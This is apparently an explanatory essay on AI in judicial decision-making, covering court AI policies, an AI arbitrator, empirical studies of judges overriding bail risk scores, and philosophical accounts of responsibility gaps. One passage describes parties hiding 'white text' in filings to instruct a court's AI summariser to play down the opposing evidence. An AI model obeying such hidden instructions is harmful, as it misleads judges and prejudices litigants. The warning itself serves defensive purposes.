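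| Disclosure | No general duty | Use, scope and place in the ruling | Tool, purpose and extent of human oversight | Optional in the ruling, but the court logs the use |
| Confidentiality | Nothing private in public chatbots | No non-public case data in private systems | No confidential data without authorisation | No sealed data in outside systems |
| Who answers | Judge | Judge | Human decision-maker | Judge |

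**Forbidden uses.** All four sets of rules bar AI from deciding cases on its own, but the Philippine rule would still allow a ruling that followed an AI recommendation on every contested point, as long as the ruling also had some other basis. The High Court in Gujarat, India, is much stricter. According to The Indian Express' *Gujarat High Court issues AI policy*, it bars any use of AI in bail or sentencing considerations, which would rule out a risk score like Loomis's. It also bars AI from evaluating evidence or drafting substantive orders.

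Gujarat's policy lets judges use AI to find precedents and extract the legal principle behind them, but forbids using it for judicial reasoning. The two are hard to separate. If the AI system misstates the principle in an earlier burglary case, the judge may apply the wrong rule, even if the rest of the reasoning is sound.

In opinions issued in December 2022, the Supreme People's Court of China said that judges may use AI results only for reference, and that users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. The right to decline matters in a busy court, where managers might otherwise treat a judge who ignores the software as inefficient.

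**Verification.** The English guidance is the most demanding, because it requires judges to always read the underlying documents. A judge who does so will discover that the burglary summary left out the eyewitness's first description. The guidance also lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI. A summary saves much less time if the judge has to read everything anyway, though it could still help them find their way around a long file. The danger is that judges under pressure will read only the summary, and nobody will notice.

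Parties may also try to manipulate the summary. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges about "white text", which a party can hide in a document by matching the letters to the background, so that software can read it but a person cannot. A party could use it to instruct the court's AI system to play down the other side's evidence. A judge who read the document wouldn't see the instruction, but might notice that the summary was wrong.

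Some uses of AI are much easier to check. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, Sir Colin Birss says he uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies, and that the chatbot is sometimes wrong.

Courts disagree most about whether judges should tell the parties that they used AI. The English position is that judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, and that this should also apply to their use of AI. In July 2025, the US federal courts adopted interim guidance that tells users to verify AI output but only encourages them to consider whether to disclose its use. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, authorises the use of AI and says that courts should not require lawyers and litigants to disclose it in their pleadings.

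The Colombian argument for disclosure is that people cannot contest something they don't know about. This seems most persuasive when the AI output concerns the facts or the result. The parties cannot see a misleading summary that influenced the judge, whereas a lawyer can look up an invented precedent cited in the published ruling. There is little reason to disclose that a judge used software to correct punctuation.

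Disclosure alone may not be enough, since Loomis knew his score but still could not examine the formula behind it. Disclosure also usually depends on the judge's honesty. Brazil partly avoids this problem by requiring the court's internal system to record any use of generative AI automatically for monitoring and audit, although judges may choose whether to mention it in a ruling. The system would not record a judge's use of a chatbot on a personal phone.

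The policies largely agree on confidentiality. English judges must treat anything they type into a public chatbot as if they had published it to the world. The Kerala High Court, the first in India to issue an AI policy, goes further and tells its district courts to avoid cloud-based AI services.

Courts can reduce this risk by running their own systems, as Colombia's Constitutional Court recommended, but every judge may then depend on the same system. In The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*, Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, says that judicial independence requires freedom from "hidden dependencies" that shape an answer before the judge has fully reasoned it through. She fears that standard prompts and summaries could gradually lead to standard outcomes.

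Individual judges cannot easily notice such a drift, so some judiciaries give one body control over AI tools. In England and Wales, a central steering group alone will oversee how courts develop, test and introduce AI tools, according to Legal Cheek. In the Philippines, the full Supreme Court must approve each tool before anyone may use it.

The policies all hold the judge responsible for the ruling. Gujarat's also treats any breach as professional misconduct. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs an AI-drafted judgment or the program's creator is responsible for its errors. A court policy can settle only the judge's responsibility, because it has no authority over a software company's liability.

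International bodies have also advised courts on AI. CEPEJ issued guidelines in December 2025 on introducing AI into the administration of justice, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has guidelines for courts and tribunals. These can help a court without its own policy, but neither organisation can discipline a judge who ignores them.

### The AI arbitrator

Arbitrators can give AI a larger role than judges can, because the parties can agree to it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing, and both sides must opt in to use it.

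The system organises the claims and evidence and summarises each side's arguments, and the parties can check that the summaries are accurate. It then assesses the merits and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator must review the draft and revise it where necessary before issuing the award.

Having the parties check the summary is a good safeguard that courts could copy. A builder will notice if the summary omits the email in which the customer approved the extra work, but an arbitrator who starts from the summary may not.

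Here the AI system interprets the evidence and proposes a result before a human reviews it, whereas the Colombian ruling was upheld because the judge had decided before consulting ChatGPT. A Colombian judge who worked the way this system does would breach the rule against delegating judicial reasoning. The parties to an arbitration have consented to the process, but that process includes a human check, so it matters whether the human actually reviews the AI's proposal.

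Data on how often arbitrators change the winner or the amount awarded, rather than the wording, would be more useful than figures on speed and cost, which would not answer this. As with risk scores, a high rate of agreement with the draft would be hard to interpret unless the association also gave some files to a second arbitrator who had not seen it.

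## Do people catch the machine's mistakes when they have the last word?

Judges often disagree with risk scores, but don't seem good at choosing when to do so. In the best experiment so far, a judge who saw a tool's advice rejected it in about a quarter of cases, and the advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Most of this research concerns US bail hearings and simple tools that add up points for things like past convictions, so it is a weaker guide to what happens when a language model drafts the ruling.

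### What a reviewer needs

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 to score people awaiting trial. It had 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points and a felony conviction added one. Anyone with 14 or more of the 24 points counted as high risk, and judges heard only the risk level, not the points. Suppose the burglar should have 13 points, but a clerk has attached another man's felony conviction to his file, raising his score to 14. The judge hears "high risk" instead of "moderate risk" and can't tell from the level that one point made the difference.

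To notice the mistake, the judge needs information from somewhere other than the tool. The burglar could say that the conviction isn't his, if anyone asks him. The judge also needs time. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that Kentucky judges heard about each case by phone from a court officer and decided within a few minutes. The judge also has to feel free to disagree, which is harder if a release that goes wrong could end up in the news along with the tool's score.

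Judges can miss even arithmetic mistakes. Sentencing guidelines, which are much older than AI, recommend a punishment based on the facts of the case. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommendation. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still influenced the sentence.

Other errors are impossible for any reviewer to catch. If 30 of every 100 people with a certain score reoffend, the score is not exactly wrong about the other 70, but a judge who detains all 100 has detained 70 people unnecessarily. Scores also sort people only moderately well. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports figures for six pretrial tools which mean that, given one defendant who later misbehaves and one who doesn't, the tools give the higher score to the one who misbehaves about 64% to 73% of the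 time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A reviewer can accept bad recommendations or reject good ones. Automation bias leads people to make the first error, and also to miss problems because the software did not flag them. Suppose software proposes the right result in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A judge who approves everything gets 80 right. A judge who reverses 20 cases at random will, on average, fix four mistakes and create 16, ending up with 68 right. Overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong, which is harder to achieve as the software becomes more accurate.

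### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Considering the risk level was optional for Kentucky judges until June 2011, when a new law required it. The law also recommended that judges set no money bail for the 90% of defendants at low or moderate risk. Before the law, judges had waived money bail in only 32% of cases. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

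Megan Stevenson was the first to study the law's effects, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but only slightly more defendants went free before trial, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Failures to appear and new crimes also increased.

Albright used the same law to test the narrower question of whether a recommendation influences judges even if it tells them nothing new about the defendant. Kentucky didn't change how it calculated risk levels, so judges who already used them learned nothing more about anyone's risk. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, decisions to waive money bail rose by about 50%.

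Some of that rise could come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required their use. Albright estimates that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendation alone, for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. As a check, Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors on the checklist. Any judge could already see that they were low-risk, yet waivers rose for them too, by about 15 percentage points.

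Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. As McKay points out, everyone can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see whether jailing someone was a mistake. In 2018, for example, a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges. White couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. After the 2011 law, a judge who released a defendant could say that the legislature had recommended it. Departing from a harsh recommendation can be risky for the same reason. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. The calls came partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

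Blame is a plausible explanation, but the data don't test it directly. Judges may instead have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Either way, judges who had the last word changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants. In Kentucky they became more lenient, as the legislature intended. Advice can also make officials harsher. Albright cites Hausman's research on US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the software stopped recommending release, although its risk predictions changed at the same time.

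Kentucky's judges did not defer automatically, however. The figures imply that they kept setting money bail in roughly half of the cases in which the law advised against it.

### Who benefited from the recommendations?

Judges also overrode the recommendations unevenly by race. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2024) compared white and Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges waived money bail at similar rates for both groups. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between white and Black defendants with identical scores.

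The racial gap probably comes mainly from differences between judges, rather than from judges overriding the recommendation more readily when the defendant is Black. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the law, the gap shrank by about 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is over 30%. Judges who saw a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. For every 10 percentage points added to that share, the response was about four points smaller.

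Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect less political protection from following a lenient recommendation. This explanation is hard to separate from other differences between counties, and the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants loses statistical significance once Albright accounts for whether the county is rural. The reason makes little difference to a Black defendant who had to find the money. The state gave every judge the same advice, and judges' freedom to reject it created a new racial gap.

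### The Dane County trial

Kentucky's reform affected the whole state at once, so researchers had to estimate what judges would have done without it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran an experiment instead. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

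The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only if the number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or history.

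Staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers could also see how often the judge's decision matched advice the judge had not seen. The percentages below come from counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which covers 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
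| Set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Set cash bail when the tool recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Set cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the tool in about three out of four cases when shown its advice (right-hand column), but would have agreed in 70% of cases without it. The advice therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. It moved the judge towards cash bail in some cases and away from it in others, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

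**Did the advice make the decisions better?** The researchers cannot observe how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released without it, just as the New York bail study had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Randomisation gets round much of this problem because the odd and even groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. In the odd group, the judge releases 500 people who then stay out of trouble, and in the even group, 520. The judge must have imposed about 20 fewer unnecessary cash bails in the even group, though nobody can say which defendants were spared or how many unnecessary bails remain. The opposite mistake, releasing someone who then gets into trouble, is easier to measure because the researchers can count those cases.

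This method measures how the advice affected the judge's decisions, not how accurate the advice was. Excellent advice would show no benefit if the judge ignored it or followed it only when it was wrong. The method assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the judge's decision. The comparison would be less reliable if defendants behaved differently because the judge told them a tool had rated them dangerous.

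Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong about any of the three risks, and did not significantly reduce either unnecessary cash bail or releases that went badly. The tool was generally harsher than the judge, and following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The judge was therefore probably right to reject much of its advice, but seeing the advice did not help the judge tell when to reject it.

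Judges may not have had much to gain from seeing the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that it would have been best to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. Even then, the rate of wrong decisions about new crime would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

Imai and colleagues found hints that the advice made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky, and that it had little effect on racial differences. Women made up only about a fifth of the defendants, so these hints are weak.

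The trial is the strongest evidence available, but its results are interim and cover only the first year of a 30-month experiment in one county. The same judge also decided cases in both groups, and may have learned from hundreds of printouts which kinds of record produce a harsh recommendation. The judge could have applied that knowledge in the odd-numbered cases, which would make the advice look less influential than it was.

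### Are any judges good at overriding?

A few people seem to catch the machine's mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them chose no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review describes what set the better judges apart. Adding details from the case reports to a model of the judges' decisions improved its predictions of what the better judges would do. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict whether someone would misbehave before trial. Both groups considered information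 beyond the score, but only the better judges used information that was relevant. The sample had 62 judges, so the better group consists of about six people, and some of them may have been lucky.

Virginia's experience with risk scores at sentencing also suggests that giving judges the freedom to disagree does not make them disagree carefully. *Judging Risk* reports that Virginia's judges varied widely in how they used the scores and were divided over whether to use them at all, although reformers had held the state up as a national model. Stevenson and Doleac, in a 2024 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges would depart from the recommendation. Most of these characteristics were associated with lighter sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. Some of the departures may have been justified,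 since age in particular can be a good reason for mercy, but it is harder to think of a good reason for the racial pattern.

Experiments with members of the public have produced similar results. In a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, people who saw a machine's advice changed their prediction about a defendant in only 7% of cases. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in the same year that people who saw an algorithm's advice made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but less accurate ones than the algorithm. The advice also affected people's predictions differently depending on whether a high-risk defendant was Black or white.

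### Is automation bias a false alarm?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They see no sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools, and in Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time. They think this should calm fears, especially among lawyers, that the technology is causing automation bias.

The Dane County judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, which suggests that judges do not routinely defer to scores. However, a high rate of disagreement does not show that judges catch mistakes. A judge who rejects a quarter of recommendations for poor reasons will still approve most of the bad ones. An average rate can also hide differences between judges, some of whom may ignore the score while others consider little else.

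Judges may also use a score without being persuaded by it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts. In pretrial hearings, these judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, which helped them manage heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge might cite a high score that supported detention but not mention a low one. Anyone reading the judge's reasons would think that the judge had independently reached a conclusion that matched the score.

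The research itself has weaknesses, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are frank about them:

- Most field studies compare courts before and after they adopted a tool, when other things may have changed too. One review of 22 such studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.
- Laboratory studies mostly use members of the public, who see a tidy list of relevant facts. Real judges have to find those facts among police reports, victim statements and whatever the defendant's manner seems to reveal.
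- Judges weigh punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may not have been a prediction at all.
- Studies usually count arrests or convictions as reoffending, which misses unreported crime and partly reflects where police choose to patrol.

Nearly all the studies are American, and they cover few tools, most of which are statistical checklists rather than modern AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one risk tool in real use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

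### Would judges check a draft ruling more carefully?

People may review a language model's draft better or worse than they review a score. The draft is easier to check in one respect, because it contains reasons and citations, so a judge who doubts a precedent can look it up. A Kentucky judge who heard "high risk" had no reasons or citations to check.

But rejecting a draft takes much more work than overriding a score. In Kentucky an override took a few words on the phone. A judge who disagrees with a 20-page draft has to write a different ruling, and a busy judge may decide that the draft is good enough. A score also leaves most of the decision open, whereas a draft settles which facts matter, what the legal question is and how to answer it.

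Drafts also keep getting better, which may make the remaining errors harder to catch. A judge who has approved 200 good drafts in a row will find it difficult to read the next one as suspiciously as a judge who finds a mistake in every third draft.

Courts have issued rulings that cited cases an AI system had invented, so some reviewers miss even errors that a quick search would expose. These incidents don't show how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody counts the drafts that judges corrected. The findings about risk scores don't show this either, because judges were often sceptical of a number from a checklist but may be less sceptical of a fluent argument that reads like their own work.

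Researchers could test this directly by giving judges realistic files and drafts, some with planted errors such as an invented precedent or a missing witness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure, which is one reason research has concentrated on bail. Planted errors partly avoid this difficulty because the researchers know what the judge should have found. The experiment would also need a group of judges who decide the same cases without a draft, since people also overlook witnesses when they work without AI.

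### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green thinks the problem lies in oversight policies as well as in the reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they cannot.

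If Green is right, adding a human reviewer can make things worse. Suppose a court is considering a score it knows is unreliable for young defendants. If no human reviewed the scores, the court would probably have to fix the tool or do without it. But if a judge has the final say, the court can buy the tool and tell critics that the judge will correct any mistakes. When the judge fails to correct one, the company and the officials who chose the tool can blame the judge, or the probation officer who passed on the score. Green calls this a false sense of security and warns that it lets vendors and agencies escape accountability for the harm their tools do.

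*Loomis* fits this description well. The Wisconsin court accepted a questionable tool because judges had discretion, but the court had no evidence that they would use that discretion well.

Green would therefore require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all and that its proposed human oversight works in practice. The public could then review and approve the plan.

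In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes debates about oversight for focusing on the professional using the system and neglecting the person whose life it affects. That person is sometimes best placed to catch a mistake, as the burglar would be if he saw the wrong conviction in his file.

The studies since 2022 weaken Green's argument in one respect, because they count against the idea that officials simply defer to the machine, at least when the machine is a checklist. But Green's main premise, that people can't do the job the policies give them, looks fairly strong. Most of the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study overrode the algorithm no better than chance, and in Dane County the advice did not improve the judge's accuracy.

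### Better conditions or fewer tools?

Defenders of human review can reply that these studies mostly tested it under bad conditions. A judge who hears two words about risk on the phone, decides within minutes and never learns how the case ended is unlikely to become good at spotting errors. Review might improve a great deal if the same judge had the underlying record, more time and regular feedback. The few judges who beat the algorithm suggest that this is possible. Judges also make plenty of errors without the tool, so removing it would not solve the problem.

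I find it hard to dismiss this reply, but it has an awkward consequence.

Courts adopt these systems largely to save time, but careful review takes up the time saved. A ministry that promises both large savings and thorough review should have to explain where the time for review will come from.

The two sides disagree partly about facts, so better evidence could narrow the dispute. Researchers could randomly assign some judges to work with the usual few minutes and others to have more time, the underlying record and feedback on past cases. They would need to count both the bad recommendations judges caught and the good ones they overrode, because a judge could catch every bad recommendation by rejecting them all. The study should also run for many months, since Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits and judges in a study may be unusually careful at first.

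If judges working under good conditions caught most of the serious errors and overrode few sound recommendations, at a cost courts would accept, the case for improving review would be strong. If they still did no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override, courts would have to make the tool itself safe enough to use or stop using it. It would also help to know whether the judges who override well keep doing so in new cases, since other judges might learn from a lasting advantage, while one that disappears was probably luck.

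Green's claim that oversight makes bad tools acceptable is about the people who buy the tools, so experiments on judges cannot settle it. The evidence would have to come from procurement files and public debates, which might show that agencies knew a tool was faulty but went ahead because a person would sign the result. If agencies regularly measured how well their reviewers performed and dropped tools whose errors the reviewers could not catch, that would count against Green.

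## Is anyone responsible when a person follows a wrong recommendation?

Usually someone is responsible, but often only for a small part of what went wrong. Suppose the judge in the burglary case hears "high risk" and orders the man's detention. The man spends eleven weeks in jail before anyone notices that somebody else's conviction raised his score. The judge who trusted the score, the clerk who mixed up two files, the administrator who bought the tool, and the developer who wrote its formula each have a reasonable excuse.

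Philosophers have debated since 2004 whether AI can leave nobody to blame for a mistake. Such cases are probably rare in a court where the judge is free to reject any recommendation. A more common danger is that most of the blame goes to the person nearest the decision, who may have had little chance of preventing the mistake.

### Control and knowledge

People normally deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is not to blame for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. If she had skipped the checks for years, her ignorance would be no excuse.

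Everyone in the burglary case meets these conditions only in part:

| | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Can release the man whatever his score | Hears the risk level, but not how the tool reached it |
| Clerk | Can check the file, but does not decide on bail | Could notice the wrong date of birth, but may not know that one conviction changes the risk level |
| Court administrator | Chooses the tool and the length of hearings | May know how often the tool errs, but has never heard of this man |
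| Developer | Writes the formula | Knows what each answer adds to the score, but not how judges will use it |

The judge has the most control over whether the man goes to jail but knows little about the score, while the developer understands the score and has no say in the case.

People can deserve some blame even when they have only partial control and knowledge. A judge who never asks the man whether the record is correct is partly to blame for not knowing that it is wrong. A clerk who rushes through hundreds of files on a manager's orders has a better excuse than one who couldn't be bothered to check. An administrator who has heard complaints about mixed-up files and done nothing may be more to blame than either.

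Some of this difficulty is much older than AI. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone whose own share seems serious, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucracies and companies create this problem without any AI. A court that kept all its records on paper could have jailed the man through the same slip.

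We can separate the two problems by imagining that one person did all four jobs. She would have had all the information, and mixing up the files would clearly be her fault, so the wrong conviction is a problem of many hands. AI adds a different difficulty. Suppose the man's record is correct, but a machine-learning model overstates the risk of people who have recently moved house, and no reasonable test would have revealed this. Even someone who did all four jobs could not have known about the error.

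### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Normally, the operator is responsible if a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, if a candle burns down a house during ordinary use, we hold the person who lit it responsible, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer. An operating manual passes control to the user by explaining what the machine will do.

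A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own behaviour while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Better programming would not remove all such mistakes, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which seems unrealistic, or accept that it cannot justly hold anyone responsible for some of the harm they do.

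This argument does not fit most of the risk assessment tools that courts use, because they are checklists with fixed points and do not learn. It fits language models better, because nobody can predict which witness a model will leave out of a summary, even though the model usually stays the same while a judge is using it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that responsibility gaps can also arise with systems that don't learn, especially where many people and organisations are involved.

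Matthias also sets a high standard for knowledge. Knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not meet it, because that does not guarantee that any particular lift will. But we often hold people responsible for risks they know only as percentages. An administrator who knows that a tool misclassifies three defendants in 100 can't say which ones, but does know to expect about 30 errors in the next 1,000 cases. That seems enough to make the administrator responsible for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and for giving the people misclassified a way to have the mistake corrected.

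### What if the judge was free to reject the recommendation?

Matthias considers the solution that courts have adopted, but only in a footnote. Software that diagnoses lung cancer would create no responsibility gap if an expert verified each diagnosis and took responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this solution because the software is meant for places that have no expert, and if every machine could have an expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place."

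A court always has a judge, so the argument does not apply to it directly. But Matthias adds that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, or because the machine has more information than its supervisor. Both can be true when a judge has only a few minutes for each hearing.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher likewise limits the problem to machines that can do a lot without human control. Danaher says that a remotely piloted military drone creates no retribution gap, because the people controlling it can be blamed. A risk score seems to be a similar tool, since it cannot jail anyone by itself. But a drone pilot can usually see what the drone is doing, whereas a judge with full control over the decision may not know that the score is wrong.

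The freedom to reject a recommendation can therefore mean very different things. Consider three judges who each detain the man because of a wrong score:

- The man tells the judge that the conviction isn't his, and the judge ignores him. This judge had control and a clear warning, and is to blame.
- The judge reads the file and questions the man, but the error is in the formula and nothing in the case hints at it. This judge owes the man reasons, and a new decision once the error comes to light, but does not deserve blame.
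- The judge hears "high risk" over the phone, with dozens of cases waiting. This judge could have rejected the score, but had no way to tell it apart from the accurate ones.

The judge on the phone is the hardest to assess. Rejecting scores at random would probably have made the decisions worse, so it seems unfair to blame this judge for not rejecting the one that was wrong. But the judge could perhaps have asked the man a question, postponed the decision, or told the court's managers that nobody could do the job properly in the time allowed. If these were realistic options, the judge shares the blame for not taking them. Otherwise, most of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the hearings this way and should have known that judges could not review the scores.

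Someone is responsible when a person follows a wrong recommendation, unless everyone did their job properly, meaning that the developer tested the tool, the administrator monitored it and gave judges enough time, and the judge looked for mistakes. A score can still be wrong in that case, but the error is then an accident rather than a failure of oversight.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that each has its own causes. The examples in the table apply their definitions to courts.

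| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A careful judge detains a man because of a flaw that nobody could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A probation officer recommends custody but cannot tell the man why he scored high |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their conduct to the public | Legislators ask why detentions have risen, and the court refers them to a company that keeps its formula secret |
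| Active responsibility | People who recognise and fulfil their duty to prevent harm | The court expects the company to test the tool for bias, and the company expects the court to do it |

The public accountability gap has causes besides opaque software. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, automation moves discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Many of them work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors for US states who could not or would not explain why their welfare systems had failed. Agencies also share data, so the burglar may struggle to find out who can correct his record.

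A gap in active responsibility can occur because people don't realise they have a duty, or because they know but lack the training or determination to fulfil it. Teaching judges that they must check scores would help those who don't know this, but it would do little for a judge who already knows and gives in to pressure to get through the day's cases.

Only the culpability gap leaves nobody responsible in the ordinary sense. In the other examples, someone is failing to fulfil a duty. The probation officer who cannot explain a score still owes the man an explanation, and could avoid the problem by not basing a recommendation on it. Calling all four "gaps" may make some of them sound more mysterious than they are. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose addressing them by designing systems for "meaningful human control", so that the systems respond to the relevant human reasons and suit the abilities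 of the people in charge.

### When people want someone to punish

Danaher argues that even if nobody deserves punishment, people will still want to punish someone. He cites experiments suggesting that people naturally punish according to what they think wrongdoers deserve, even when they say they care more about deterrence. As machines cause more harm, he expects the desire to punish to go unfulfilled more often, because machines cannot deserve punishment and their makers often won't. He calls this mismatch the retribution gap. He thinks compensation gaps are easier to fill, because the law can make someone pay without proving fault.

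Danaher holds that people deserve this kind of punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The burglary case would therefore probably produce a retribution gap even though several people were at fault. The clerk's slip took a second, but the man may have lost his job and his flat during those eleven weeks. It would be unjust to punish the clerk in proportion to that harm, but a punishment that fits the slip might seem insulting to the man.

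Danaher worries that people will look for scapegoats, or lose trust in a legal system that punishes nobody. He also thinks the gap could give opponents of retribution a chance to win support for other responses to harm. A strict believer in retribution might reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher agrees about what people deserve, but the frustrated wish to punish could still do damage.

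*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with limited control over an automated system tend to be blamed when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers mainly blamed human error, and the operators had indeed shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the operators used a misleading reading instead. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that contributed to the accident.

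In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Early on, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. A video showed the driver looking down before the crash. Elish argues that the people in these cases took more of the blame than their control over the system justified, not that they did nothing wrong.

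Sometimes the technology gets the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had already spent months on the case before it became public, and the technician had no way to see the malfunction. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. This puts judges at a disadvantage, because reporters can name the judge the day after a released defendant kills someone, while it might take years to get access to the formula behind the score.

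These cases illustrate the idea but don't show how common moral crumple zones are. Elish also studied perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability. A judge has much more authority than a plant operator, so blaming the judge is more often fair. The idea seems to fit a clerk or probation officer better than a judge.

A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame, as Albright suggested about Kentucky. The two effects are compatible because a recommendation protects only a judge who follows it.

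### Doubts about the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace a harm to a human, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible.

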